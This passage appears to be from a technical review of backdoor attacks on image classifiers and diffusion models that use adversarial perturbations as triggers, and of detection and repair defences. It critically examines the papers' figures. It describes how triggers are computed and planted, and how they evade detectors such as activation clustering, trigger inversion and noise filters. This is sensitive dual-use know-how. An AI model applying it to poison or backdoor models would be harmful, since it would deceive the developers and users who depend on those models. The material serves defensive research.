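Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Gaussian Noise-Based Algorithm for Enhancing Backdoor Attacks*, object that AdvDoor's perturbation is rather strong, uneven and easy to see, and that it varies a lot between pairs of classes. They blame the way AdvDoor computes it, which in their view leaves the direction of the perturbation uncontrolled. (Hong Huang's group is not the one led by Binxiao Huang that measured no-poison baselines on CIFAR-10.)

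Their evidence about visibility consists of pictures, in which AdvDoor's triggers look blotchy and their own look like fine, even grain. They did not measure the difference or ask viewers to judge it. They also don't state the perturbation budget, so the triggers may look different because one was stronger than the other.

GN-TUAP, short for Gaussian-noise TUAP, uses nearly the same DeepFool loop as the 2018 attack, except that the attacker adds Gaussian noise to each step before adding the step to the running perturbation. The noise for each pixel has mean 0 and variance 0.01. The poisoning works as in AdvDoor.

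### Whether the geometric argument holds

Hong Huang and colleagues justify the noise with a two-dimensional drawing. A point represents an image, a straight line represents the decision boundary, and a circle around the point just touches the line. They argue that every point on the circle is a smallest perturbation, so the computed step could go in many directions. Noise centred on the right direction should then make a perpendicular step more likely.

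The drawing does not support this. All points on the circle are equally far from the image, but only one of them lies on the boundary. There is only one shortest step to a straight boundary, the perpendicular one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to compute that step, so the noise has no error to correct.

The complaint is more justified when the boundary is curved. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes that DeepFool's perturbation reaches the boundary but may not be perpendicular to it. It proposes an extra projection step that uses the gradient to turn the perturbation towards the perpendicular. Random noise contains no information about the gradient, so it can't make this correction.

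In an image with thousands of pixel values, nearly all of the random noise runs parallel to the decision boundary. According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), to change a linear classifier's answer, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial step, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10). *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat.

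In the earlier linear example, the frog scored −4 and each weight was +0.02 or −0.02, so the shortest step to the boundary, which is perpendicular to it, has length 4/‖w‖, or about 3.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with variance 0.01 has a length of about 0.1 × 55 = 5.5, but its component along the step is only about 0.1. Adding the noise therefore turns the step about 57 degrees away from the perpendicular. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same noise is too weak to matter. Hong Huang and his co-authors don't specify the scale.

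Adding up the steps for many images averages out some of this noise, so it affects the final trigger less than a single step. The noise could still make the trigger look more even, because it changes pixels that DeepFool would have left almost alone. That would explain the pictures even if the direction is no better. Varying the amount of noise would help to test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

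### Success rates and the poisoning rate

The success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack and victim | AdvDoor's trigger | GN-TUAP |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, ResNet | 90.44% | 96.73% |
| One-to-one, VGGNet | 93.32% | 94.67% |
| Many-to-one, ResNet | 89.23% | 92.43% |
| Many-to-one, VGGNet | 92.72% | 93.00% |

GN-TUAP did better in every row, by 0.3 to 6.3 points. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points, a lot for a backdoor attack. In the many-to-one tests, two attacks with other kinds of trigger reached 94% to 97%.

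Hong Huang and colleagues give the poisoning rate in these comparisons as 30%. In the one-to-one attacks, this probably means 30% of the source class, or 1,500 images, which is 3% of the training set, the rate they give for a later one-to-one test. It can hardly mean 30% of the training set, or 15,000 images, because a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. In the many-to-one attacks, a rate of 30% would put about three poisoned images in the target class for every genuine one, which a defender would notice just by counting labels. With so much poison, a high success rate is weak evidence for the quality of the trigger. The comparisons also lack a baseline without poisoning.

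The researchers admit that their algorithm "heavily relies on the original dataset and model structure" and may work poorly without reliable access to both. They describe the attacks in the table as cross-model but don't name the surrogate for each victim, so the results don't show how much less effective the attack becomes when the surrogate is a poor match.

### Detection by class pair

Hong Huang and his co-authors tested activation clustering, the detector that looks for two groups among a network's responses to one label, on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 1,500 poisoned images each. They report an average detection rate of about 7.4% for GN-TUAP and 20.5% for AdvDoor's trigger. These figures average three measures: precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned), recall (the share of poisoned images that the detector flags), and the F1 score, which combines the two. Recall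 alone is easier to interpret:

| Detector and dataset | AdvDoor's trigger | GN-TUAP |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | 24.1% | 5.9% |
| Activation clustering, CIFAR-100 | 52.9% | 13.9% |
| Spectral signatures, CIFAR-100 | 24.6% | 6.5% |

Recall was 82.8% for a patch on CIFAR-10. This figure and the CIFAR-10 figure for AdvDoor's trigger are consistent with AdvDoor's abstract, which gives more than 80% for the patch and less than 29% for its own trigger.

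Activation clustering's success against AdvDoor's trigger depended heavily on the classes, which the average does not show. It found none of the poisoned images in seven of the ten CIFAR-10 pairs and 78% to 82% of them in the other three. In those three pairs, about 42% of the images it flagged were not poisoned.

The detector flagged some GN-TUAP images in six pairs, but never more than 23% of them. Most of these detections mean little, even though counting pairs makes GN-TUAP look easier to detect. If the target class contained its 5,000 genuine images and 1,500 poisoned ones, 23% of randomly flagged images would be poisoned. The detector's precision exceeded this in only one of the six pairs, where the attack made deer look like birds to the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, activation clustering found poisoned images in eight of ten pairs for AdvDoor's trigger and in three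 for GN-TUAP.

GN-TUAP therefore seems harder to detect, even though the geometric argument fails. It is less clear whether the noise is the reason, because the two triggers may have had different budgets.

The researchers also suspected that the attack is easier to detect when the two classes look very different. They graded twelve pairs of German traffic signs by whether the signs differed in pattern, shape and colour. Activation clustering's recall averaged 2% when only the pattern differed, 36% when the shape or colour differed too, and 51% when all three did. They suggest that distant classes need a stronger perturbation, which causes more unusual activations. But clipping limits the perturbation's strength, so another possible explanation is that perturbed images from a distant class remain further from the target class.

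Each of these averages covers only four pairs. Among the pairs of signs that differed in all three respects, recall ranged from 0% to 88%. Spectral signatures found poison in three of the twelve pairs and did no better on the third group than on the second. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering missed every poisoned image when the attack turned horses into trucks, even though the two look nothing alike.

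### Noise filters

A trigger that resembles noise might be vulnerable to denoising. The 2018 test blurred images before they entered a trained network. Hong Huang and colleagues instead filtered the whole dataset, as a developer might do without knowing which images were poisoned. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists this kind of purification among the standard defences used before or during training.

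The victim was a VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 3% of the images poisoned. The averages over nine class pairs were:

| Filter | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Non-local means | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| Wiener | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 83.0% | 34.7% |
| Wavelet | 79.6% | 92.6% |

The wavelet filter, which splits an image into components of different scales and suppresses the weak ones, gave the best trade-off. The researchers write that it reduced the attack's success rate by about 18–20%, to roughly 75%, but their own averages show a smaller fall of 16 points, to about 80%.

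In a test that appears to cover a single class pair, the attack's success rate stayed between 72% and 83% at five strengths of wavelet filtering, and it was lowest at the weakest. The strongest median, mean, Gaussian and Wiener filters reduced the success rate to less than a third, but they also reduced clean accuracy to less than a quarter.

The 35% clean accuracy after Gaussian blur is odd, because the blur in the 2018 test lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Perhaps this blur was much stronger, or the researchers trained the network on blurred images and tested it on sharp ones.

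They say the trigger survives because filters remove random noise, whereas the perturbation is closely tied to each image's content. That doesn't fit a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image. A simpler explanation is that filtering the training set leaves a weakened version of the same pattern on all the poisoned images, which still have the false label, so the network can learn that version instead. Liao and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker could exploit this by blurring the poisoned images in advance.

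### Fine-tuning, unlearning and input checks

The researchers also tested three defences that act after training, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet as the victim model. Super-fine-tuning retrains the network with a changing learning rate to make it forget the trigger. I-BAU is an unlearning method, and SCALE-UP checks incoming images for triggers.

| Defence | Many-to-one: success / clean accuracy | One-to-one: success / clean accuracy |
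|---|---|---|
| Super-fine-tuning | 27.5% / 54.1% | 21.1% / 51.1% |
| I-BAU | 72.5% / 27.6% | 11.0% / 26.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 58.5% / 74.5% | 49.9% / 76.8% |

Hong Huang and his co-authors take these results as evidence of strong resistance. But clean accuracy was above 90% before the defences, and a ten-class network that is right only 27% of the time is too inaccurate to use. The I-BAU results are therefore stronger evidence that the repair failed than that the backdoor is resilient. The tests also leave out AdvDoor's trigger, so they can't show whether the added noise helped.

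On traffic signs, super-fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a many-to-one attack from 95.67% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.68% to 97.41%. The researchers think the trigger is easier to forget on this dataset because the images within each traffic-sign class are similar. Super-fine-tuning also reduced the success rates of three other attacks to below 1% on this dataset, so the result probably has little to do with the GN-TUAP trigger. Two other defences, SCALE-UP and MOTH, left GN-TUAP's success rate at 47.88% and 97.72% respectively.

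### Moving the attack to image generators

A diffusion model generates pictures from noise. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real pictures until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger in a backdoor attack on diffusion models. These models have no class labels to falsify, so the attacker chooses a target image, such as a picture of a hat, that the model should produce whenever the starting noise contains the trigger. Earlier attacks of this kind used visible triggers such as a grey box, a stop sign or a pair of glasses.

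To poison a training image x, the attacker adds the trigger τ at strength s:

r = x + sτ

In ordinary training, the noised picture at step t is

α(t) x + β(t) × noise

where α(t) shrinks towards zero, so that only noise is left at the end. For a poisoned example, the target image y takes the place of x, and the process drifts towards r:

α(t) y + ρ(t) r + β(t) × noise

This sequence begins with the hat and ends in noise centred on r. By learning to reverse it, the network learns to turn noise that contains the trigger into the hat. The total loss has the same two parts as in a classifier attack, with y in place of the false label.

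However, the attacker needs more control than in AdvDoor. A classifier's training set pairs each image with a label, so poisoning the dataset is enough. An ordinary diffusion training set has no place for the hat as the answer to a perturbed image, so the attacker has to change the training procedure. Han and his co-authors assume an attacker who trains the model and then publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face. Such an attacker also has other options. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on defending diffusion models, describes an attack called EvilEdit that plants a backdoor by editing a small number of parameters, without any training or data.

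### How the trigger is made and how well it works

To make the trigger, Han and colleagues train a small generator network against an ordinary image classifier. The generator produces the perturbation τ and a slight spatial distortion f, and training minimises

−H(C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x))

Here C is the classifier, ⊗ applies the distortion, and H is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from its original output. The attacker keeps only τ. This loss pushes images away from their current class but not towards any particular one, so τ is a UAP rather than a TUAP.

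With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, UIBDiffusion's triggered noise produced the target image 100% of the time. VillanDiffusion, the earlier attack whose training method UIBDiffusion uses, succeeded 56% of the time. UIBDiffusion's advantage was clearest at lower poisoning rates. At 2%, the average structural similarity between the output and the target (1 for identical images) was 0.96 for UIBDiffusion and 0.01 for VillanDiffusion. At 5%, it was 0.99 for both, which is hard to reconcile with VillanDiffusion's 56% success rate.

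Moderate poisoning rates barely affected the quality of ordinary pictures. With a shoe as the target, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower values mean better pictures, was 20.3 without poisoning, 19.1 at 5% and 38.0 at 90%. The attack also worked with all eleven samplers, the procedures that carry out the denoising. But it did much worse on a score-based model, another type of diffusion model, where it succeeded 12% of the time at 50% poisoning and 82% at 98%. The claim that one trigger is effective on all diffusion models therefore holds only if the attacker can poison almost all the training data for some models.

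### In what sense it is the same attack

As in AdvDoor, the attacker computes a universal perturbation on a classifier and trains the victim to associate it with a false output, but here the perturbation has no connection with that output. A TUAP aimed at "bird" contains something that classifiers treat as evidence for birds, whereas the calculation of τ doesn't involve the hat. In the shoe test, the trigger never produced the target without poisoning. In this respect, UIBDiffusion's trigger is closer to the grid of Liao and colleagues, a faint fixed pattern that the victim learns to associate with the target entirely from the poisoned examples.

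Han and colleagues attribute UIBDiffusion's success to a shift in the distribution of the starting noise, similar to the shift a visible trigger causes. This doesn't explain why the pattern should be adversarial. The starting noise is spread equally in all directions, so a random pattern of the same length would leave the same overlap between triggered and ordinary noise.

The reported length of the trigger is puzzling. UIBDiffusion gives 1.80 for its trigger on CIFAR-10 images and 6.21 for earlier ones. Measured along the trigger's direction, ordinary noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adding a trigger of length 1.80 raises the mean to 1.80. A cut-off that includes 99% of triggered noise would be at 1.80 − 2.33 = −0.53, and about 70% of ordinary noise lies above that. A model that produced the hat from nearly all triggered noise would therefore also have to produce it from most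 ordinary noise, which the good FID scores rule out. The trigger in the starting noise must be stronger than the reported length suggests, perhaps because the researchers measured it on a different scale.

They compared their trigger with two other adversarial patterns. A UAP made by the original method succeeded 43.75% of the time, and one made by a later method, GUAP, never succeeded. They say the original UAP changed the noise distribution only slightly, so strength may partly explain the difference. They report no test with a random pattern of equal magnitude.

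A test on classifiers suggests what such a control might show. *Invisible and Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Compressed Deep Neural Networks* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared targeted universal perturbations with random patterns at the same budget of 8/255. The attacker prunes a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero, and plants the backdoor while fine-tuning the rest. On traffic signs, with half the weights removed, the universal perturbation succeeded 99.92% of the time and the random pattern 98.20%. With 99% removed, the rates were 98.85% and 47.52%. Phan and colleagues reason that images with the universal perturbation already lie near the decision boundary, so a network with little spare capacity has to change less. If diffusion models behave similarly, a large one might learn a random pattern almost as well, but diffusion models have no such decision boundary,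 so the comparison may not carry over.

### Defences for diffusion models

Han and his co-authors tested two defences that use trigger inversion, Elijah and TERD. Elijah detected every model poisoned by BadDiffusion, an earlier attack with visible triggers, and reduced the attack's success rate to zero. It detected none of the UIBDiffusion models at poisoning rates from 5% to 90%, and that attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The pattern Elijah recovered from these models didn't activate the backdoor. TERD detected all noise containing a box or stop-sign trigger but none containing the UIBDiffusion trigger.

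The researchers attribute this to the trigger's lack of clear structure, which makes the trigger hard for the inversion methods to reconstruct. That is plausible, but a random pattern also lacks clear structure, so the results don't show that evasion requires an adversarial perturbation. The researchers also didn't test an inversion method designed to look for faint patterns.

UIBDiffusion also reports that the attack still succeeds at least 99% of the time when random noise is added. This is a weaker test than it would be for a classifier, because a diffusion model's input is mostly random noise anyway.

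### A separate perturbation for each image

In the attack by Binxiao Huang and colleagues, the attacker computes a new perturbation for every image, both when poisoning the training set and when using the backdoor, and can choose a different target class each time. Huang and colleagues call these perturbations positive triggers because they move an image towards the target class even on a clean network. With 1% poisoning and a perturbation limit of about 13/255, the success rate averaged over all target classes was 98.53% on CIFAR-10, 85.48% on traffic signs and 22.23% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Using a different patch for each class gave 94.71%, 23.6% and 0.23%. Spectral signatures didn't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, and Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to detecting the attack because there is no single patch to recover. Two repair methods reduced success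 on CIFAR-10 to 7.19% and 28.45%, but they also reduced clean accuracy to 38.76% and 67.41%.

But positive triggers are less convenient for the attacker than a TUAP. The attacker computes a TUAP only once, and anyone who has the pattern can then add it to any picture without a network. With positive triggers, the attacker must use a surrogate to compute a new one for each picture, so they can't prepare a trigger for an image that doesn't exist yet, such as the next frame from a camera. The attacker also loses exclusive control of the backdoor. Only people who have the fixed pattern can use it, but anyone with a similar surrogate can compute targeted perturbations, and poisoning has made the victim model more vulnerable to all of them.

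## Detecting backdoors with adversarial perturbations

Defenders can use the same calculation that gives an attacker a trigger. Someone who receives a trained network can compute universal perturbations on it and check whether one class is suspiciously easy to reach. They can also add a perturbation to each incoming image and see how the network's prediction changes. But clean networks have universal perturbations too, so a defender may find a pattern that works on nearly every image without knowing whether anyone planted it.

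### The cheapest perturbation for each class

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends images to a given class. A defender can run the same kind of search with a universal perturbation in place of the patch. The aim is to find, for each class t, the smallest budget at which a single perturbation moves most images into t:

ε(t) = the smallest ε for which some v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε gives Pr[ f(x + v) = t | y ≠ t ] ≥ q

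Here q is a success rate that the defender chooses, such as 90%. The search needs the model and some clean images:

1. Choose a class t and a budget.
2. Compute a perturbation v within that budget, using essentially the loop with which Liao and colleagues made their trigger in 2018, but on images of every other class.
3. If v reaches the success rate q, try a smaller budget. If it doesn't, try a larger one.
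4. Repeat for every class, and flag any class whose budget is far below the others.

As with Neural Cleanse, the trigger sets an upper limit on ε(t) for its target class. If a trigger with a budget of 10/255 works on 95% of images, ε(t) can't exceed 10/255.

Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to faint triggers. When Yang and colleagues tested it on models they had poisoned with their checkerboard trigger, its anomaly index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, well below the usual alarm threshold of 2.

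How well the search by budget works against a TUAP should depend on how easy the target class was to reach before the poisoning. In the earlier linear example, a frog scored −4, and the matched pattern at 10/255 added 2.4. The effect is proportional to the budget, so bringing the frog to zero takes about 17/255. Suppose poisoned training continues until the triggered frog scores +4. The trigger now adds 8, and a budget of 5/255 is enough to reach zero. The table compares this with a model in which frogs start closer to the boundary:

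| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Frog's score without the trigger | −4 | −2 |
| Budget needed before poisoning | 17/255 | 8/255 |
| Frog's score with the trigger, after poisoning | +4 | +2 |
| Budget needed after poisoning | 5/255 | 5/255 |

Suppose each model has nine other classes. In the first model, they need budgets of 14, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 19 and 20 steps out of 255. The poisoned class, at 5, is about five scaled MADs below the median, so the defender flags it. In the second model, the other nine need 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12 steps. The poisoned class, also at 5, is only 1.6 scaled MADs below the median, so the model passes.

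In the second model the trigger worked before any poisoning, since −2 + 2.4 is above zero. The no-poison baseline is therefore a rough guide to how well the search should do. The traffic-sign trigger of Liao and colleagues succeeded on 1.6% of images without poisoning, so a working backdoor at that budget ought to stand out. The Silent Killer triggers succeeded on 46% to 74% of images in clean networks, which leaves much less room for poisoning to lower the cost. (Both attacks were one-to-one, so the defender would have to search each pair of classes separately.)

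In the linear example, the direction of the trigger gives the attacker no further protection. If poisoned training raises the frog's score to +4 with a random pattern, the smallest perturbation needed afterwards is also 5/255. The backdoor is hidden because a small perturbation was already enough to reach the class before poisoning.

The defender also needs a search good enough to find the shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested DeBackdoor, a detector that queries a model without access to its gradients. It searches for triggers by simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error, and reports a backdoor if one reaches a success score of about 90%. They used a setting meant for faint triggers added to the whole image. For the true target class, the best trigger it found scored 7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the ImageNet subset.

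That looks like a failure of the search. Hirano and Takemoto had found TUAPs easily even on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks, so a gradient-based search might well have reached the threshold on the poisoned model. It might also have come close on a clean one, in which case a fixed threshold of 90% would risk false alarms.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives a broader view of trigger inversion. TrojAI was a US government research programme in which teams tried to tell clean models from backdoored ones over many rounds. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. In two rounds on object detection, one team reached an AUC of 0.96 and 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

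The report warns that the method assumes a trigger that is consistent and small in the network's feature space. A TUAP is consistent, but the report's hard cases include triggers that resemble benign patterns in the data and models in which several triggers lead to the same class. A network with a TUAP backdoor may have both problems, since other natural perturbations can also lead to the target class.

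A defender who compares the classes of one model does so without knowing what a clean model would look like. *Cassandra* (Zhang, 2021; not the Zhang who led AdvDoor) learns this from examples. As Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, the defender trains many clean and backdoored models, computes universal perturbations on all of them, and trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of perturbations apart. Its training covers only the backdoors that the defender thought to include, so a defender worried about AdvDoor should include models poisoned with TUAPs. Xue and colleagues object that most users lack the resources to train so many models.

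### Perturbing an image to see whether its label holds

Xue and colleagues propose a much cheaper test, which examines images and needs only one universal perturbation. They reason that a picture of a frog with a trigger is a "bird" to the network because of the trigger, so disturbing the rest of the picture shouldn't change the answer. An ordinary picture has no trigger to hold its label in place. The steps are:

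1. Compute an untargeted universal perturbation on the suspect model, using 300 clean images.
2. Add it to the image under examination.
3. If the label changes, treat the image as clean. If it stays the same, treat the image as triggered.

The defender can apply this to a training set before retraining, or to each input once the model is in use. Xue and colleagues tested it on three datasets, with a different network for each, and compared it with STRIP. That earlier detector blends each input with pictures from other classes and becomes suspicious if the network's answers hardly vary. Each rate comes from 2,000 triggered or 2,000 clean test images:

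| Dataset | Triggered images caught: perturbation / STRIP | Clean images passed: perturbation / STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.63% / 63.40% | 90.66% / 67.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% / 96.32% | 89.82% / 89.57% |
| Traffic signs | 99.91% / 73.95% | 98.85% / 88.80% |

Xue and colleagues used weak triggers in this comparison and acknowledge that blending an image with others can destroy a weak trigger. The gap might be smaller with bright triggers.

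The perturbation has to be universal, because one computed for a single triggered image is designed to change the model's label for that image, "bird", and so targets the trigger itself. With three methods that compute a separate perturbation for each image, the detection rate fell as low as 65.22%, and the share of clean images accepted as clean fell as low as 41.92%.

The method wrongly flagged about 9% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, both of which have ten equal classes, but only about 1% on traffic signs, which have 43. This is roughly what would happen if the perturbation pushed nearly every image into one class, because images already in that class would keep their label and the defender would flag them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that universal perturbations tend to favour a few dominant labels, and in a poisoned model the backdoor's target class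 would be a natural candidate. Xue and colleagues don't report which labels the perturbed images received.

In a 1% attack on CIFAR-10, filtering the training set at the reported rates would remove 499 of the 500 poisoned images and about 5,000 of the 49,500 clean ones. Losing a random tenth of the clean data would do little harm, but if the explanation above is right, these 5,000 might be almost all the genuine pictures of one class.

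The false alarms also undermine Xue and colleagues' claim that a flagged image implies that the model has a backdoor and reveals its target class. Clean images get flagged too, and some images would surely keep their labels, and so be flagged, on a clean model. Xue and colleagues measured both rates on backdoored models only, so there is no figure for how many images the test would flag on a clean one. The results support using the test to sort images when the model is backdoored, but they provide little evidence that it can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

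The reasoning behind the test may not hold for a TUAP, because the defender's perturbation and the attacker's trigger would be patterns of the same kind and similar strength. Xue and colleagues expect the trigger to survive because the perturbation has a low limit per pixel and, they say, alters only a limited number of pixels. But a limit per pixel doesn't restrict how many pixels change. They report an L2 norm of 3.05 for the CIFAR-10 perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, that is about 14/255 for every value in the image, comparable to the budgets of the triggers described earlier.

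If the defender's perturbation also pushes images towards "bird", a frog with the trigger is still labelled "bird" and the test catches it. But a perturbation that pushes away from "bird" may cancel the trigger. In the linear example, the strongest perturbation against the target class at 10/255 is the matched trigger with all its signs reversed. Adding it to the triggered frog restores the original picture, so the label changes back to "frog" and the defender passes the image as clean. The same perturbation could undo only about 8% of the change made by a patch that shifts its pixels by half the brightness range.

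The published tests don't settle this, because Xue and colleagues used only squares, crosses and thin rectangles as triggers. They made the triggers up to 80% transparent and still caught at least 96% of triggered images at that setting. But a white square that is 80% transparent can still change a dark pixel by 51 steps out of 255, over three times the average change that the defender's perturbation appears to make. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations of backdoor defences also use simple, visible patches, and that researchers almost never test an attacker who knows the defence.

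### Detectors made for adversarial examples

A defender who only wants to reject manipulated inputs doesn't need to know whether the model is poisoned. An input carrying a universal perturbation is an attack even on a clean model, so a detector is right to flag it. This avoids the main difficulty of searching the model for a backdoor, provided that the detector can recognise such inputs.

In *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used four detectors designed for adversarial examples to look for backdoors. All four need access to the model's internals and some clean images (1,000 in this study).

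The first, model mutation, adds random noise to the network's weights 100 times and counts how often an image's predicted label changes. An ordinary adversarial example tends to lie close to the decision boundary, so a little noise often changes its label. Jin and colleagues found that images with a backdoor trigger keep their label even under noise strong enough to change the labels of most clean images. They therefore propose two rounds, one with weak noise to catch images whose labels change too easily and one with strong noise to catch those whose labels hardly change.

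The second detector follows the image through the network. At each layer, a simple classifier guesses the label from the activations. A frog with a trigger looks like a frog in the early layers and like a bird in the later ones, while a clean image usually keeps the same label throughout. Let pᵢ be the share of clean images whose guessed label changes at layer i. The score is a sum over the layers:

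log pᵢ if the label changes at layer i, and log(1 − pᵢ) if it doesn't

If 2% of clean images change at a given layer, an image's score drops by 3.9 if it changes there and by 0.02 if it doesn't. An image with a very low total score is suspicious.

The other two detectors compare the image with genuine images of the class the network assigns to it. Kernel density estimation uses the last hidden layer. If h is the image's list of activations and hᵢ are those of the genuine images, the density is the average of

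exp(−‖hᵢ − h‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. A low density means that the image lies far from its supposed class.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at relative distances instead, and uses several layers. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from the image to its k nearest genuine neighbours, in increasing order, then

LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ))

If a clean image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is about 1.7. If another image lies further out, with neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14, the distances are nearly equal in proportion and its LID is about 8.5, which is why a high LID is suspicious.

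Jin and colleagues planted backdoors with a white or coloured square in models for digits, traffic signs and faces, and with a watermark across the whole picture in another face model. They also tested an untargeted UAP, but only as an attack on a trained model. Nobody had planted it as a trigger. The AUC figures were:

| Attack | Model mutation | Changes between layers | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
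| Square, digits | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Square, traffic signs | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Square, faces | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Watermark, faces | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| UAP, digits | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| UAP, traffic signs | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| UAP, faces | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Squares were easy to detect. The watermark was harder to detect for three of the four methods, and Jin and colleagues suggest this is because it covers the whole image, as a TUAP does. Yet LID, which did badly on the watermark, performed best overall on the UAPs.

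A planted TUAP combines features of both kinds of input, which may make it hard for model mutation to detect. On a clean network, images with the perturbation may lie close to the boundary, where weak noise would reveal them. Poisoning moves them further into the target class. In the linear example, the triggered frog ended with a score of +4, the same as the bird picture in the Silent Killer example. Such an image could be about as stable as a genuine bird and pass both rounds. It would become unusually stable only with more poisoning, so an attacker might prefer a moderate success rate to a perfect one.

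The detector that looks for changes between layers should be less sensitive to how much of the effect came from poisoning. A faint perturbation leaves the picture looking like a frog, so the early layers will probably still respond as they would to a frog, while the later layers must respond as they would to a bird for the attack to work. The detector's AUC was at least 0.93 for every attack in the table, but it fell to 0.75 on digits and 0.80 on faces for another attack, which hides its trigger from anyone inspecting the training set.

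Kernel density depends on the same assumption as activation clustering, and a TUAP may violate it in the same way. Kernel density can be a weak test even without poisoning, as its AUC was 0.66 for UAPs on traffic signs. LID had an AUC of 0.99 on the same attack, perhaps because it uses more than one layer.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the detectors work on "universal perturbations or invisible triggers", and their data cover each of these. They tested LID on the hidden-trigger attack and on a backdoor whose trigger changes with the input, and its AUC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. (The hidden-trigger face model classified only 36% of clean images correctly, against 96% for a clean model, so its results are not very informative.) But none of the models they tested had learned a universal adversarial perturbation from mislabelled images, which is the case that matters for AdvDoor.

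The time these methods take may also limit where people can use them. Classifying a traffic sign took 1.6 milliseconds. Checking it took 246 milliseconds with model mutation and 3 to 10 with the other three methods. On the larger face network, LID took about 200 milliseconds per image.

Some detectors that work well on adversarial examples failed completely on backdoors. Feature squeezing compares the network's confidence before and after a simple change to the image, such as smoothing it or reducing the number of colours. Region-based classification adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label. Adversarial perturbations often lose their effect under such changes, but Jin and colleagues found that the network still assigned the target label to images with backdoor triggers.

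They illustrate this failure with squares and a watermark, which a median filter leaves intact. The blurring test by Liao and colleagues showed that a computed perturbation can be more fragile. Comparing a network's predictions before and after a blur might therefore detect some TUAPs, though it would miss a white square.

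## Removing the backdoor by adversarial training

Once a defender has detected a backdoor, repairing the model may be easier than training a new one, which takes time and trustworthy data. In several repair methods, the defender computes adversarial perturbations on the suspect model, gives the perturbed images their correct labels, and trains the model on them. AdvDoor's poisoned images are much the same, except that their labels are false, so this kind of repair should work against its trigger.

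### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, first computed untargeted perturbations, which are meant to cause any wrong answer, for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean network, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes. On backdoored networks, at least 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the backdoor's target class, although the calculation doesn't involve that class.

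The perturbed images also resembled triggered images inside the network. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between the two in the last convolutional layer, for perturbations from a clean network and from a backdoored one. The distance was 67% smaller with the backdoored network when the trigger was a slight warping of the image, but only 17% smaller when it was a patch. They suggest that poisoning creates neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that searching for a perturbation tends to activate these neurons.

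They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Let P be the trigger, ℓ the number of poisoned images, and m a term that shrinks as the clean classes become better separated. The share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger is at least

c ℓ‖P‖² / √( c²ℓ²‖P‖⁴ + (ℓ‖P‖² + m)² ), where c = √2 − 1

With many poisoned images, m has almost no effect on the bound, which approaches 0.38. The perturbation and the trigger could then be up to 67 degrees apart, so the proof falls well short of supporting Mu and colleagues' description of them as "very similar".

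The proof also assumes that the trigger is at right angles to all the training images, which is false for a TUAP. In the simple networks that Kumano and colleagues analysed, a TUAP is a blend of training images, so an adversarial perturbation would resemble the trigger even without poisoning. In the earlier linear example, the perturbation that moves a frog towards "bird" fastest is the matched trigger itself, on both the clean and the poisoned model. A defender therefore can't use the resemblance to detect an AdvDoor backdoor, but it should help them remove one by adversarial training.

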